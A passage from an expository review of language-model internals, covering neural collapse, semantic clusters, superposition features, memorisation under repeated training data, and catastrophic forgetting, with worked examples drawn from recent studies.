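Larger models thus moved towards some parts of neural collapse but not others. The relation between loss and spread within groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence because the researchers tested seven measures. The relations between loss and the measures for even spread over a sphere and the nearest average were much stronger statistically (p = 0.0002 and 0.0001), but they come from one small design and don't show that collapse caused the lower loss.

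The measure of spread may also exaggerate the effect of model size. The usual measure divides the squared spread within two groups by the squared distance between their averages. Wu and Papyan divide by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to groups that are hard to separate. If all of a model's representations double in length, the usual ratio stays the same but theirs falls to a quarter. The averages moved further from the centre in wider and longer-trained models, so greater length could explain some of the apparent collapse.

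Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that this kind of measure produced a false trend of about a hundredfold in an earlier version of the paper. With the usual ratio, larger models were not consistently more collapsed. Abrahao also withdraws earlier evidence based on the average cosine between groups. As shown above, group averages of equal length around a common centre must have an average cosine of −1/(C − 1), whether or not the network has learned anything, so only the variation between the angles can show whether they are equal.

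Abrahao's main argument is that complete collapse would be the wrong target for a language model. The output layer can give different probabilities only to different representations. If the choice between "spoon" and "stick" depends on the context, the representations of those contexts must therefore stay apart. For a pair of tokens, Abrahao proves that

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where D is the average squared distance of the representations from their centre and q is the average probability of the first token. I measures how much the context reveals about which of the two tokens to expect, and R is the largest allowed difference between their output weights. If the tea and paint sentences are equally common, q is 0.5 and I is 0.37. With R at 2, D must be at least 0.37. This doesn't contradict the theory that the two sentences come to point in the same direction, because (k, 1) and (k, −1)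 remain 2 apart however large k becomes.

In four pretrained models, all 286 pairs of tokens that Abrahao examined obeyed the corresponding limit, but the typical spread was 21 times the minimum. Across 14 models, 79–91% of the variation was between contexts with the same next token, except in one unusual model, and 4–12% was between broad categories of tokens. Abrahao interprets the large remainder as stored information about the context, while others interpret it as an unfinished collapse.

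The evidence supports only part of that interpretation. Within a category, the averages of different tokens were further apart when the context supplied more information. This held even when the information was measured in one model and the spread in another. But differences between these averages make up only 4–13% of all variation, and the total spread within a category showed no consistent relation to the information from context. The proof rules out complete collapse wherever the choice depends on context, but it doesn't show that all the remaining variation is useful.

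Some researchers still treat more collapse as a goal. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined three versions of the language model BERT that others had trained to reduce gender bias. In all three, the average representations of gendered words lined up more consistently with the output weights, but the other three measures of collapse did not improve consistently. Xu, Chen and colleagues then developed a form of fine-tuning that encourages this alignment.

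### Clusters that disappear

In a long text, almost every context is unique and has only one next token in the data. Such contexts don't share a list of possible continuations, so the usual theory of collapse predicts that their representations will reflect only the next token. Yet language models learn similarities of meaning, and Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis investigated how these could arise.

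The first experiment used 800 inputs. Each input consisted of a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a type of circle, square, triangle or star, with three variants of each colour and shape. The correct answer was one of eight labels that combined a colour with a shape, so "768, dark red, small circle" had the label "red circle". When the correct label is "red circle", the loss doesn't count "red square" as a smaller error than "blue star".

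The researchers trained transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 passes through the data. At intervals, they compared the representations of every pair of inputs. If the representations reflected meaning, two red circles should be the most similar, a red circle and a red square less so, and a red circle and a blue star the least. After collapse, only inputs with the same label should be similar.

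After 30 passes, the similarities in the largest model followed the number of shared attributes. In some models, the correlation with this pattern came close to 1, so the representations contained hardly any other structure. By the end of training, the pattern had weakened and the representations had moved towards the collapsed arrangement. The largest models showed both the strongest pattern and the largest later shift towards collapse, so the early clusters were not simply the result of limited capacity. Grouping by label didn't explain the clusters either, because the same rise and fall appeared when the researchers left out all pairs with the same label.

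A simplified calculation shows how the early clusters can arise. Suppose all combinations are equally common and an untrained network gives each of the eight labels a probability of 1/8. "Dark red" occurs with the four red labels, each in a quarter of cases. Its average error is therefore 1/4 − 1/8 = +1/8 for each red label and −1/8 for each blue one. "Light red" has the same average errors, so the first training step moves the two shades in the same direction even though they are separate tokens. For "small circle", the average errors are +3/8 for each of the two circle labels and −1/8 for each of the other six.

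The similarities in the middle column below come from adding the changes for an input's colour and its shape. This assumes that the output weights for the eight labels start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other. The calculation leaves out the unique numbers, which have little effect at first because each occurs only once in 800 inputs.

| Compared with a red circle | Cosine after the first step | Cosine after full collapse |
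|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 1 | 1 |
| A blue circle | 0.5 | −0.14 |
| A red square | 0 | −0.14 |
| A blue square | −0.5 | −0.14 |

Shape matters more than colour at first because knowing the shape leaves two possible labels, while knowing the colour leaves four. With further training, the network has to distinguish the individual labels, and full collapse would remove all differences except those between labels.

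Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis prove a related result for a network that adds up the vectors of its input tokens and scales the total to a fixed length. This network has no attention and only one hidden layer, so the early clusters don't require attention or depth. The clusters later disappear only if the total is scaled. Without scaling, the same network ends up with representations clustered by meaning.

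Two more complicated artificial languages gave similar but less complete results. In one, the kinds of subject and verb together determined which objects could follow, and some kinds of verb were much more common than others. In the other, which earlier word mattered depended on how the sentence was nested. In both, clusters by meaning appeared early and then weakened. In the nested language, they were still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in the narrowest models. The collapse was most visible in the last layers. In the colour and shape experiment, earlier layers could keep the clusters by meaning.

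All these networks saw the same data thousands of times, and the researchers acknowledge that pretraining rarely works that way. Abrahao tested the prediction on saved versions of two families of real language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. Abrahao grouped tokens into ten categories by their representations in the finished model, then measured how much of the variation lay between categories at each saved stage of training.

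In Pythia, this share rose from about 3% to a peak of 15–21% within the first 512 steps, then fell to a low of about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Of the other two, one barely recovered and one kept declining, which Abrahao can't explain. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the share rose from almost zero to 20%, fell to 8%, recovered to 12% and ended at 11%. Grouping the tokens by part of speech gave a curve of the same shape, so the choice of categories doesn't account for the shape.

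More training can therefore at least partly erase meaningful clusters while the model's predictions keep improving. If repetition packed related things ever more tightly, we would expect neither the decline nor the recovery. The decline in real models may be milder than it looks, because these figures are shares of the total variation. A category's share also falls when the model adds other information about the context, even if the categories stay equally far apart.

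### Features that share space

A representation usually encodes many properties at once. Partway through the sentence about tea, it might indicate that the text is English, that it is a story and that the next word is probably a tool. Researchers often assume that each of these properties, or features, has its own direction, and that the representation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

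There are far more useful features than numbers in a representation, so the features can't all have directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This method, called superposition, works if few features are active at the same time.

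For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions lie 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours seem to be active at 0.31 and the other two at −0.81. If each output unit subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero, all four false readings disappear.

The method can fail when two features are active together. If their directions are 144 degrees apart, their sum points in the direction of the feature between them. That inactive feature then reads 0.62, while the two active ones read only 0.19. Two neighbouring features don't cause this error when they are active together. A network with limited space may therefore do better if features that often occur together have similar directions, and this would be one reason why related features form clusters.

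Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's representations from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. Its loss is typically

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the original representation, x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for each feature in use.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied about 16,000 features that such an autoencoder had found in one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They recorded which features were active in the same 256-token stretches of text across 50,000 documents and grouped the features on that basis alone. The features in each group also tended to point in similar directions. When they divided the features into two groups, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text.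 With three groups, the English part split mainly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

The paper calls these groups "lobes", after the specialised regions of the brain, but describes the analogy as playful. Agreement between grouping features by activity and grouping them by direction was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. In a second test, predicting a feature's lobe from its direction was 74 standard deviations more accurate than with random directions.

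These figures rule out chance, but some overlap is expected anyway, because two features with similar directions will often respond to the same representations and so be active in the same passages. The tests also don't show that the code lobe works independently, as a brain region might. Researchers could test this by removing the features in one lobe and checking whether only the matching abilities suffered.

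On a smaller scale, Li and colleagues looked for pairs of concepts with the same relation. For instance, the step from Austria to Vienna should resemble the step from Switzerland to Bern. Their first search found mostly noise, partly because one of the strongest directions in an early layer encoded word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. Removing such directions made the relations clearer. But their method chose the directions that best separated known relations, so it was bound to produce some improvement.

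Later work has questioned whether single directions are the right units to group. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites evidence of features that are hierarchical or need several dimensions. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder might cover such a circle with several separate directions, which would look like a group of related features even though the model represents the days as one continuous shape.

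### Where units lie

In the brain, neurons with similar responses can be physically close together. Neighbouring patches of skin send signals to neighbouring patches of cortex, which form a distorted map of the body. The auditory cortex has a similar map of pitch. One common explanation is that short connections save space and energy. Neighbouring neurons also share many inputs and influence one another, so Hebbian learning would tend to give them similar responses.

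Experience can change these maps. Merzenich and colleagues reported in 1984 that after monkeys lost a finger, much of the cortex that had responded to it began to respond to the neighbouring fingers.

Hebb also proposed that cells that are repeatedly active together form a cell assembly, a group with connections strong enough for activity in one part to reactivate the rest. Cells in an assembly can be far apart, and neighbours on a map need not belong to the same assembly.

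The units of a standard transformer have positions in a list but no distances between them. If a programmer swapped units 1 and 500 in a hidden layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, every output would stay the same. So if a picture shows similar units side by side, whoever made the picture arranged them that way. Attention heads are a partial exception because each head uses its own block of units, but there are no distances between the blocks either.

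In the lobes of Gemma-2-2b, features are close together if their directions are similar, and a single direction can involve many units.

Programmers can assign locations to a network's units. TopoLM (2025), a language model by Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, places the units of each layer on a two-dimensional sheet. An extra term in the loss is lower when nearby units have similar activity. After training, the sheets contained patches of units with similar responses, including patches that preferred nouns or verbs, as some areas of the human cortex do. This suggests that predicting text while keeping the activity of nearby units similar is enough to produce brain-like patches, but not that prediction alone would produce them. The extra term is also only a stand-in for the disadvantage of long connections, since the model's weights can still connect any two units in successive layers.

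### Model clusters and human categories

Clusters of inputs could be tight and still differ from the categories people use. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The human data came from classic psychological studies of the 1970s, in which people judged whether things belonged to categories such as birds and furniture, and how typical they were. The researchers then automatically grouped various language models' representations of the same words.

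The resulting groups matched the human categories well above chance. Larger models did not always produce closer matches, and some versions of BERT did as well as or better than much larger models.

The models matched people less well within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the similarity between a word's representation and its category's representation only weakly reflected such judgements. A model can therefore group birds together without placing the birds people consider most typical at the centre of the group.

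Shani and colleagues also scored both sets of categories on how compactly they stored information and how much detail they lost. The models' clusters scored as more efficient. The researchers conclude that models favour compression, while human categories keep distinctions that are useful in other ways. The score doesn't account for those uses, so a higher efficiency score doesn't mean the models' categories are better. The main comparison also used representations of isolated words, which may leave out distinctions that a model makes when "penguin" appears in a sentence.

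## What repeated text in the training data does

Repeating a text during training makes a model more likely to recite it, as we would expect from the comparison with strengthened synapses. Repetition can also make the model worse at predicting other text, though in one kind of fine-tuning it makes the model better at solving new problems. Recall and general ability therefore need separate tests.

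### How researchers measure memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage extractable if the model, choosing its most probable token at every step, reproduces the passage exactly when given the text that came before it in the training data. For example, a phone number in the training data is extractable if the model produces the right digits when given the beginning of the sentence that contains it.

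The researchers tested the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. Most passages in the Pile have few or no copies, so they took equal-sized samples of passages at different levels of repetition, from 2 to about 900 copies. They then checked whether the models could supply the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each passage.

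The share of passages that could be extracted from the model rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. Going from 10 to 20 copies raised the share about as much as going from 100 to 200, so each further copy added less. This is consistent with training updates that shrink as the model's predictions improve.

Some passages are so predictable that a model could complete them without having seen them. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

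The result also depends on the prompt's length. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A model that fails to recite a text may therefore still have stored it.

Repetition reduces memorisation under another definition. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how much a model's performance on a text depends on whether that text was in the training data. Among about 38,000 texts with near-copies, this score fell as the number of near-copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. If a text has a hundred near-copies, leaving one out hardly changes the model, so the score is low even if the model can recite the text perfectly. Extraction instead measures the combined effect of all the copies.

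### From one exposure to 128

A text copied hundreds of times on the internet may differ from a rare text in other ways, so repetition may not be the only reason a model recites it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) avoided this problem by controlling how often each text appeared. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 103 billion tokens, 5% of which came from old books. They divided the book excerpts into 12 groups that were about equally predictable to a model that had not trained on the books. The excerpts in each group appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 128.

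To test recall, the researchers gave the model 100 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 32 correct tokens. They called a passage extractable if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.81 per token. A measure like this can rise suddenly while the model improves gradually. For example, if the probability of every token rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the product rises from 0.01% to 0.55%, and the passage becomes extractable.

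Extraction rose with the number of exposures, but with diminishing returns, before levelling off. Carlini and colleagues had also found diminishing returns. Only about 1% of the passages were extractable, partly because most of those tested came from the middle of an excerpt, and the model reproduced the beginnings much better.

A second model had the same design but learned partly by filling in gaps. Its training moved a section from the middle of a text to the end, so that the model could use the words on both sides to predict it. Each copy of a book excerpt had its gap in a different place. Extraction rose roughly in a straight line with the number of exposures. It was lower than in the ordinary model after a few exposures but higher after 128, at least for passages of 32 tokens. The two models did almost equally well on eight standard tests, so a difference in general ability probably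 doesn't explain this. How recall grows therefore depends on what the model has to predict at each exposure, as well as on the number of exposures.

Recall can rise much more steeply in fine-tuning. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each, and made three training passes over the data. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16% of the items with 5 copies, 64% of those with 10 and 95% of those with 20. Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size, reproduced almost none of the items with 10 copies, 8% of those with 20 and 62% of those with 50.

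In this experiment, the number of copies varied between items, but a second experiment used the same 50 items at every number of copies. Gemma-2-2B recited none of them after training on one copy of each, 36% after five copies and 90% after ten, so repetition itself must have caused most of the increase.

The researchers could also prevent the increase. When they limited how strongly any single example could change the weights, LLaMA recited almost nothing with up to 10 copies, though it still recited everything with 50. When they also added random noise to the updates, none of the four models they tested recited any item, even with 50 copies. But the noise reduced LLaMA's accuracy from 81% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

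### Copies that are not identical

Near-copies of a text can make a model memorize it almost as much as exact copies do. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) generated 100 artificial passages of about 100 tokens and inserted each one ten times into a book. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. In some versions, they kept one copy of each passage unchanged and replaced a few tokens in the other nine.

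They measured memorisation by membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. The score in the table is the chance that this method ranks a passage from the training data as more likely to have been included than a similar passage that was not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |
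| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten identical | 0.90 |

The small difference between the last two rows is not surprising, because a passage with four new tokens still trains the model on nearly the same predictions. It is more surprising that copies with a third of their tokens replaced still helped. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), the team later found, in peer-reviewed work, that near-copies with 10% of the text altered keep 60–80% of the effect of exact copies.

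Studies that count only exact copies underestimate how often a model was trained on some passages. Companies often delete identical stretches of 50 or more tokens from their training data, but a copy with a few scattered changes can get past this filter. In the Pile, almost 30% of the duplicated passages that Shilov and colleagues examined also had at least one near-copy with no more than four changed tokens, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies.

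Membership inference detects whether a text left a trace in the model, which doesn't mean the model can recite it. Noor and colleagues compared three membership inference scores on items that had all been in the training data. Given one item that the model recited and one that it didn't, even the best score ranked the recited item higher only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The near-copies may therefore have contributed less to recitation than the table suggests.

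### When repetition makes general prediction worse

Researchers measure the harm from repetition by testing models on text that is not in the training data. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from documents that all appeared the same number of times, with the copies scattered through the training data.

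Repeated documents were fixed at 10% of the training tokens, so making more copies of each meant drawing from a smaller pool. In the standard run of the largest model, which used 20 tokens per parameter, the repeated documents took up about 690 million tokens. That could be 10 copies of 69 million tokens or 1,000 copies of 690,000.

The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of copies. It was lower with a few copies of a large pool and, in general, with a great many copies of a tiny one. The worst case was about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model, and about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. The worst number of copies hardly changed with the length of training, but the pool at that number was larger when training was longer.

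The researchers fitted a formula to the worst number of copies:

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger thus has its worst case at about a ninth as many copies. The formula can't hold for large models, though. At about 62 billion parameters it gives a worst case of one copy, which is no repetition at all. The researchers themselves advise against using it for exact predictions at that scale. They also write that the most damaging pool grows faster than the amount of computing, but their own fit has it growing slightly more slowly, as computing to the power of 0.93.

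The word "destroys" in the title is too strong for the measured effect. In the worst cases, the loss was 1.0–4.2% higher than without repetition. But small differences in loss can be expensive to make up. From the six standard runs without repetition, Chudnovsky and colleagues estimated how the loss L falls as the number of calculations used in training, C, grows:

L = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

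For the largest model, the formula gives a loss of about 2.93 with the full amount of computing and about 3.01 with two thirds of it. The difference is less than 3%, which is about how much repetition raised the loss in the worst case. By this measure, repetition wasted a third of the largest model's computing and 19% of the smallest model's.

The repeated documents made up 10% of the training, so the waste should have been close to 10% if they had simply taught the model nothing. The 33% figure suggests that they also interfered with what the model learned from the other 90%. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to only six points. They consider the peak at an intermediate number of copies more reliable.

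Chudnovsky and colleagues report that Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar peak in 2022, in an experiment where repeated text also made up 10% of the tokens. Hernandez and colleagues linked the damage to weakened induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If that is right, storing particular passages interfered with a general method of using context.

### Why the damage peaks

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in linear regression, a much simpler system. The correct output depends on many inputs, but the learner receives only m of them. In each example, the hidden inputs raise or lower the output, and the learner may wrongly attribute this effect to the inputs it receives.

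These false connections partly cancel out across a large set of different examples, but copies of one example produce identical ones, which add up. If each has a typical size of 1, ten independent ones add up to about 3.2 (the square root of 10), while ten identical ones add up to 10.

The paper gives an exact formula for the error on new examples. It becomes much simpler if there are many more unique examples than visible inputs, and if there are so few repeated examples that they hardly overlap. Each repeated example then contributes an error of about

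(n + r²m) / (n + rm)²

where n is the number of unique examples and r is the number of copies. If there are d repeated examples, the remaining m − d directions in the space of visible inputs contribute 1/n each. These errors are fractions of the error that the learner could not avoid anyway, because some inputs are hidden.

The table shows this approximation for 100 visible inputs and 10,000 training examples in total. In every row except the first, 1,000 of those examples are copies.

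| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Error from each repeated example | Total added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.28% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.84% | 1.9% |

The error from a single repeated example grows with the number of copies but cannot exceed 1/m, which is 1% here. Once the learner fits that example almost perfectly, further copies have almost no effect. The total error is therefore highest at an intermediate pool size, where many examples each have a strong influence. This peak occurs at a larger pool size for learners with more visible inputs, as it does for larger language models.

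This regression has no layers or attention, so a peak of this kind doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers. The peak in language models may still have a different cause. Testing for a shared cause would require checking whether the most damaging documents leave false connections in the model.

### Repeating a whole collection or a subject

Repetition does little harm when spread evenly over a large collection. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to about four passes through the same text are almost as good as an equal amount of new text. This is consistent with the damage Chudnovsky and colleagues found, because no small group of documents has an outsized influence when everything appears four times.

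Li and colleagues asked whether the limit depends on the subject. They mixed ordinary web text with mathematics, computer code, Wikipedia or medical text. They kept the total number of tokens fixed for each model size, so each additional pass through the added text replaced some web text. Loss on new text from the same source was lowest after 5–6 passes for mathematics, 4–5 for code and 3–4 for Wikipedia and medicine.

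This comparison favours repetition because the alternative to repeating the mathematics was training on unrelated web text. The researchers also compared repeated text with new text from the same source. Four passes through a quarter of the mathematics were only slightly worse than one pass through all of it. With Wikipedia, two passes through half the text did a little harm, and more repetition raised the loss sharply.

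Mathematical texts may use the same methods repeatedly, so that practising on one problem helps with others, while an encyclopedia article contains many facts that are little help in predicting the facts in other articles. Li and colleagues explain more generally that with each pass the model learns more of a text's regularities but also more of its accidental details, and that a more predictable text contains fewer such details. They found that sources with a lower loss tolerated more passes, with a correlation of −0.94. However, the data points come from only four sources, so another property of those sources could explain the pattern equally well.

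When Li and colleagues repeated mathematics up to four times in place of new mathematics, the loss on scientific papers and news hardly changed. The worst cases in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments involved far more copies, from about 155 to 1,400. Li and colleagues also found that larger models can benefit from slightly more passes if their training data grow in proportion. This finding and Chudnovsky and colleagues' finding about model size could both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because the studies looked for different numbers. Li and colleagues were looking for the best number of passes for the repeated subject, while Chudnovsky and colleagues were looking for the number that did most harm to prediction in general.

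### Repeating a few hundred examples of reasoning

Much heavier repetition can help in fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues trained models on worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. Every run in the table had 51,200 training steps, with one solution per step. Accuracy is averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of difficult science questions. The fourth column shows how often Olmo3-7B's most probable token was the correct one in the solutions it had trained on.

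| Passes | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B, accuracy on new problems | Olmo3-7B, correct tokens in training solutions | Qwen3-4B, accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B solved more than twice as many problems after 128 passes through 400 solutions as after one pass through 51,200. Its accuracy stopped improving around when it had memorised the training solutions. The smaller Qwen3-4B got worse with more than eight passes, but it still did better after 128 passes than after one.

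Part of the improvement came from Olmo3-7B finishing more of its attempts, since an unfinished attempt can't give a correct answer. After one pass, it finished only 24% within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

The run with 51,200 different solutions contained just as many endings as the run with 400, so the amount of practice in ending a solution does not explain why the model learned more from seeing the same endings again. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has, but they treat the cause as an open problem. The content of the solutions seems to have mattered little, since solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones in a smaller experiment.

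Repetition also made Olmo3-7B worse at predicting solutions it had not trained on, and its loss on them rose substantially with the number of passes. This is normally a sign of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples at the expense of new ones. Anyone who had relied on that loss to decide when to stop would have stopped training too early.

### How far "practice strengthens" fits

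The idea that practice strengthens memory describes recall in language models fairly well. A model is generally more likely to recite a text when the training data contains more copies of it, and near-copies probably help too. But the number of copies needed differs greatly between models and training methods, so the comparison with practice indicates the direction of the effect but little about its size.

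Repeated text can make a model worse at general prediction, although a simple rule of practice suggests that repetition should help. In the model with 344 million parameters, 155 copies did more damage than either a few copies or thousands, although the same rule suggests that the effect, good or bad, grows with repetition.

Chudnovsky and colleagues did not test whether their models could recite the repeated documents, so we don't know whether the damage was greatest where recitation was improving fastest. The reasoning experiments come closer to measuring recitation and damage in the same model. As Olmo3-7B went from one pass over its training solutions to 32, it became better at reproducing them, worse at predicting solutions outside its training set and better at solving new problems. Only the first change follows from the idea that practice strengthens what the model practises.

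## Forgetting, spacing and varied practice

How well a language model retains a fact can depend more on what it learns next than on how it learned the fact. In one experiment, changing the later training raised accuracy on an earlier fact from about 8% to 46%, while changing how the model first learned the fact made no clear difference.

### Why new learning overwrites old

A model whose weights stay fixed forgets nothing, however much time passes. Forgetting is a side effect of further training, which changes weights that the old knowledge depends on. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in networks that learned one set of material after another.

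A single unit with three weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is the sum of the weights from the active inputs. Suppose question A activates the first two inputs and should produce 1, while question B activates the last two and should produce −1. All weights start at zero. Gradient descent trains the unit on one question until the answer is right, then switches to the other.

| Training so far | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
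|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.5, −0.25, −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| A, B, A | 0.88, 0.13, −0.75 | 1 | −0.63 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.88, −0.06, −0.94 | 0.81 | −1 |

The first round of B undoes three quarters of what the unit learned about A, because both questions use the middle weight. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but the gradient for B contains no information about A. Alternating between the questions moves the weights towards those values. The second round of B lowers the answer to A by only 0.19, and a third would lower it by 0.05.

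*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports a similar trend in networks that kept returning to old tasks while learning new ones. Learning the other tasks caused less forgetting of the first task each time, and almost none by the last few rounds. The retraining a task needed fell roughly as a power law in the number of earlier rounds.

### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

People forget too, but learning one new fact rarely makes them forget a whole subject. In 1995 McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed an explanation, the theory of complementary learning systems. According to the theory, the cortex stores general knowledge in overlapping patterns of activity, so learning about robins also helps with sparrows. The cortex learns slowly because, as with the shared weight above, large and rapid changes could damage what is already stored.

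The hippocampus learns single episodes quickly. Even similar episodes activate largely separate sets of its neurons, which limits interference between them. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes in a process called replay. The cortex can then learn them gradually, mixed with what it has already learned.

The three researchers illustrated this with a network that had been trained on birds and fish and then had to learn about penguins, which are birds but swim. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about the other animals. When the penguin was mixed with the old examples, learning about it took longer but did little damage.

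Damage to the hippocampus often destroys recent memories and spares old ones, and place cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps. Both observations fit the theory, but neither proves that the cortex learns from this replay.

Pretraining resembles learning in the theory's slow cortex, because it mixes many subjects throughout. Fine-tuning on one subject is more like training on the penguin alone. A standard language model has nothing like the hippocampus to feed new episodes into its weights gradually.

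### Forgetting curves in pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how fast models forget. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. In two versions of the experiment, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, repeated word for word in one version and newly paraphrased each time in the other. The probability of the correct phrase rose sharply after each exposure and fell again as training on ordinary text continued.

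The researchers tracked R, the share of the gain that remained t steps after its peak. It fell in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a log(t₂/t₁)

Each doubling of the number of steps therefore removed about the same share of the gain. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but this line reaches zero, which a power law never does. The difference matters because they suggest that a model can never learn a fact that comes up too rarely, since each gain disappears before the next exposure. They base this on extending the line, so the rarity threshold is a hypothesis.

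In a version of the larger model that had trained on about 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a for exact recall was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. The model gained more from identical copies at first but lost those gains faster, so it ended at a similar level with both. The advantage of paraphrases was less consistent late in pretraining, when the model forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster than identical ones on questions that combined several sentences.

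Human forgetting also starts fast and then slows, and psychologists often describe it with a power law, but similar curves don't imply a similar cause. With identical copies, forgetting slowed late in pretraining, but the slowdown disappeared when Chang and colleagues kept the size of the training steps constant. A model's forgetting depends on the number, size and content of later updates, not on the passage of time itself.

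Some forgetting may come from weight decay. If decay removes 0.1% of every weight at each step, only 37% of an earlier change remains after 1,000 steps unless later gradients reinforce it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that the timescale of this fading largely determines which parts of the training data a finished model fits best.

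Forgetting may also stop before it is complete. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), researchers inserted a batch of new text into training and tracked how much of it stayed memorised. The share fell towards a floor, which was higher in larger models. Part of the floor could be text that a larger model would have predicted correctly without having seen it.

### Twenty facts, one after another

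O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a model can keep learning facts without losing earlier ones. They invented twenty facts, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on one fact at a time, so training on each new fact changed weights that training on previous facts had already changed.

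Some models trained on statements that repeated each fact in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples of each fact: rewordings, questions with answers, descriptions of a consequence, and contrasts with common knowledge.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid. Under strict grading, an answer had to give the requested conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted a statement of the fact. With lenient grading, the original model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact in its prompt and 91% with it.

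Even after training on a single fact, repetition left the lenient score 26–28 percentage points higher than the strict one, because the model could often recite the fact but not answer the question. With varied examples, the gap was 3–4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. But training on 24 different ways of asking for and restating the fact reduced the gap from 27 to 5 points, even though none of them showed how to apply it.

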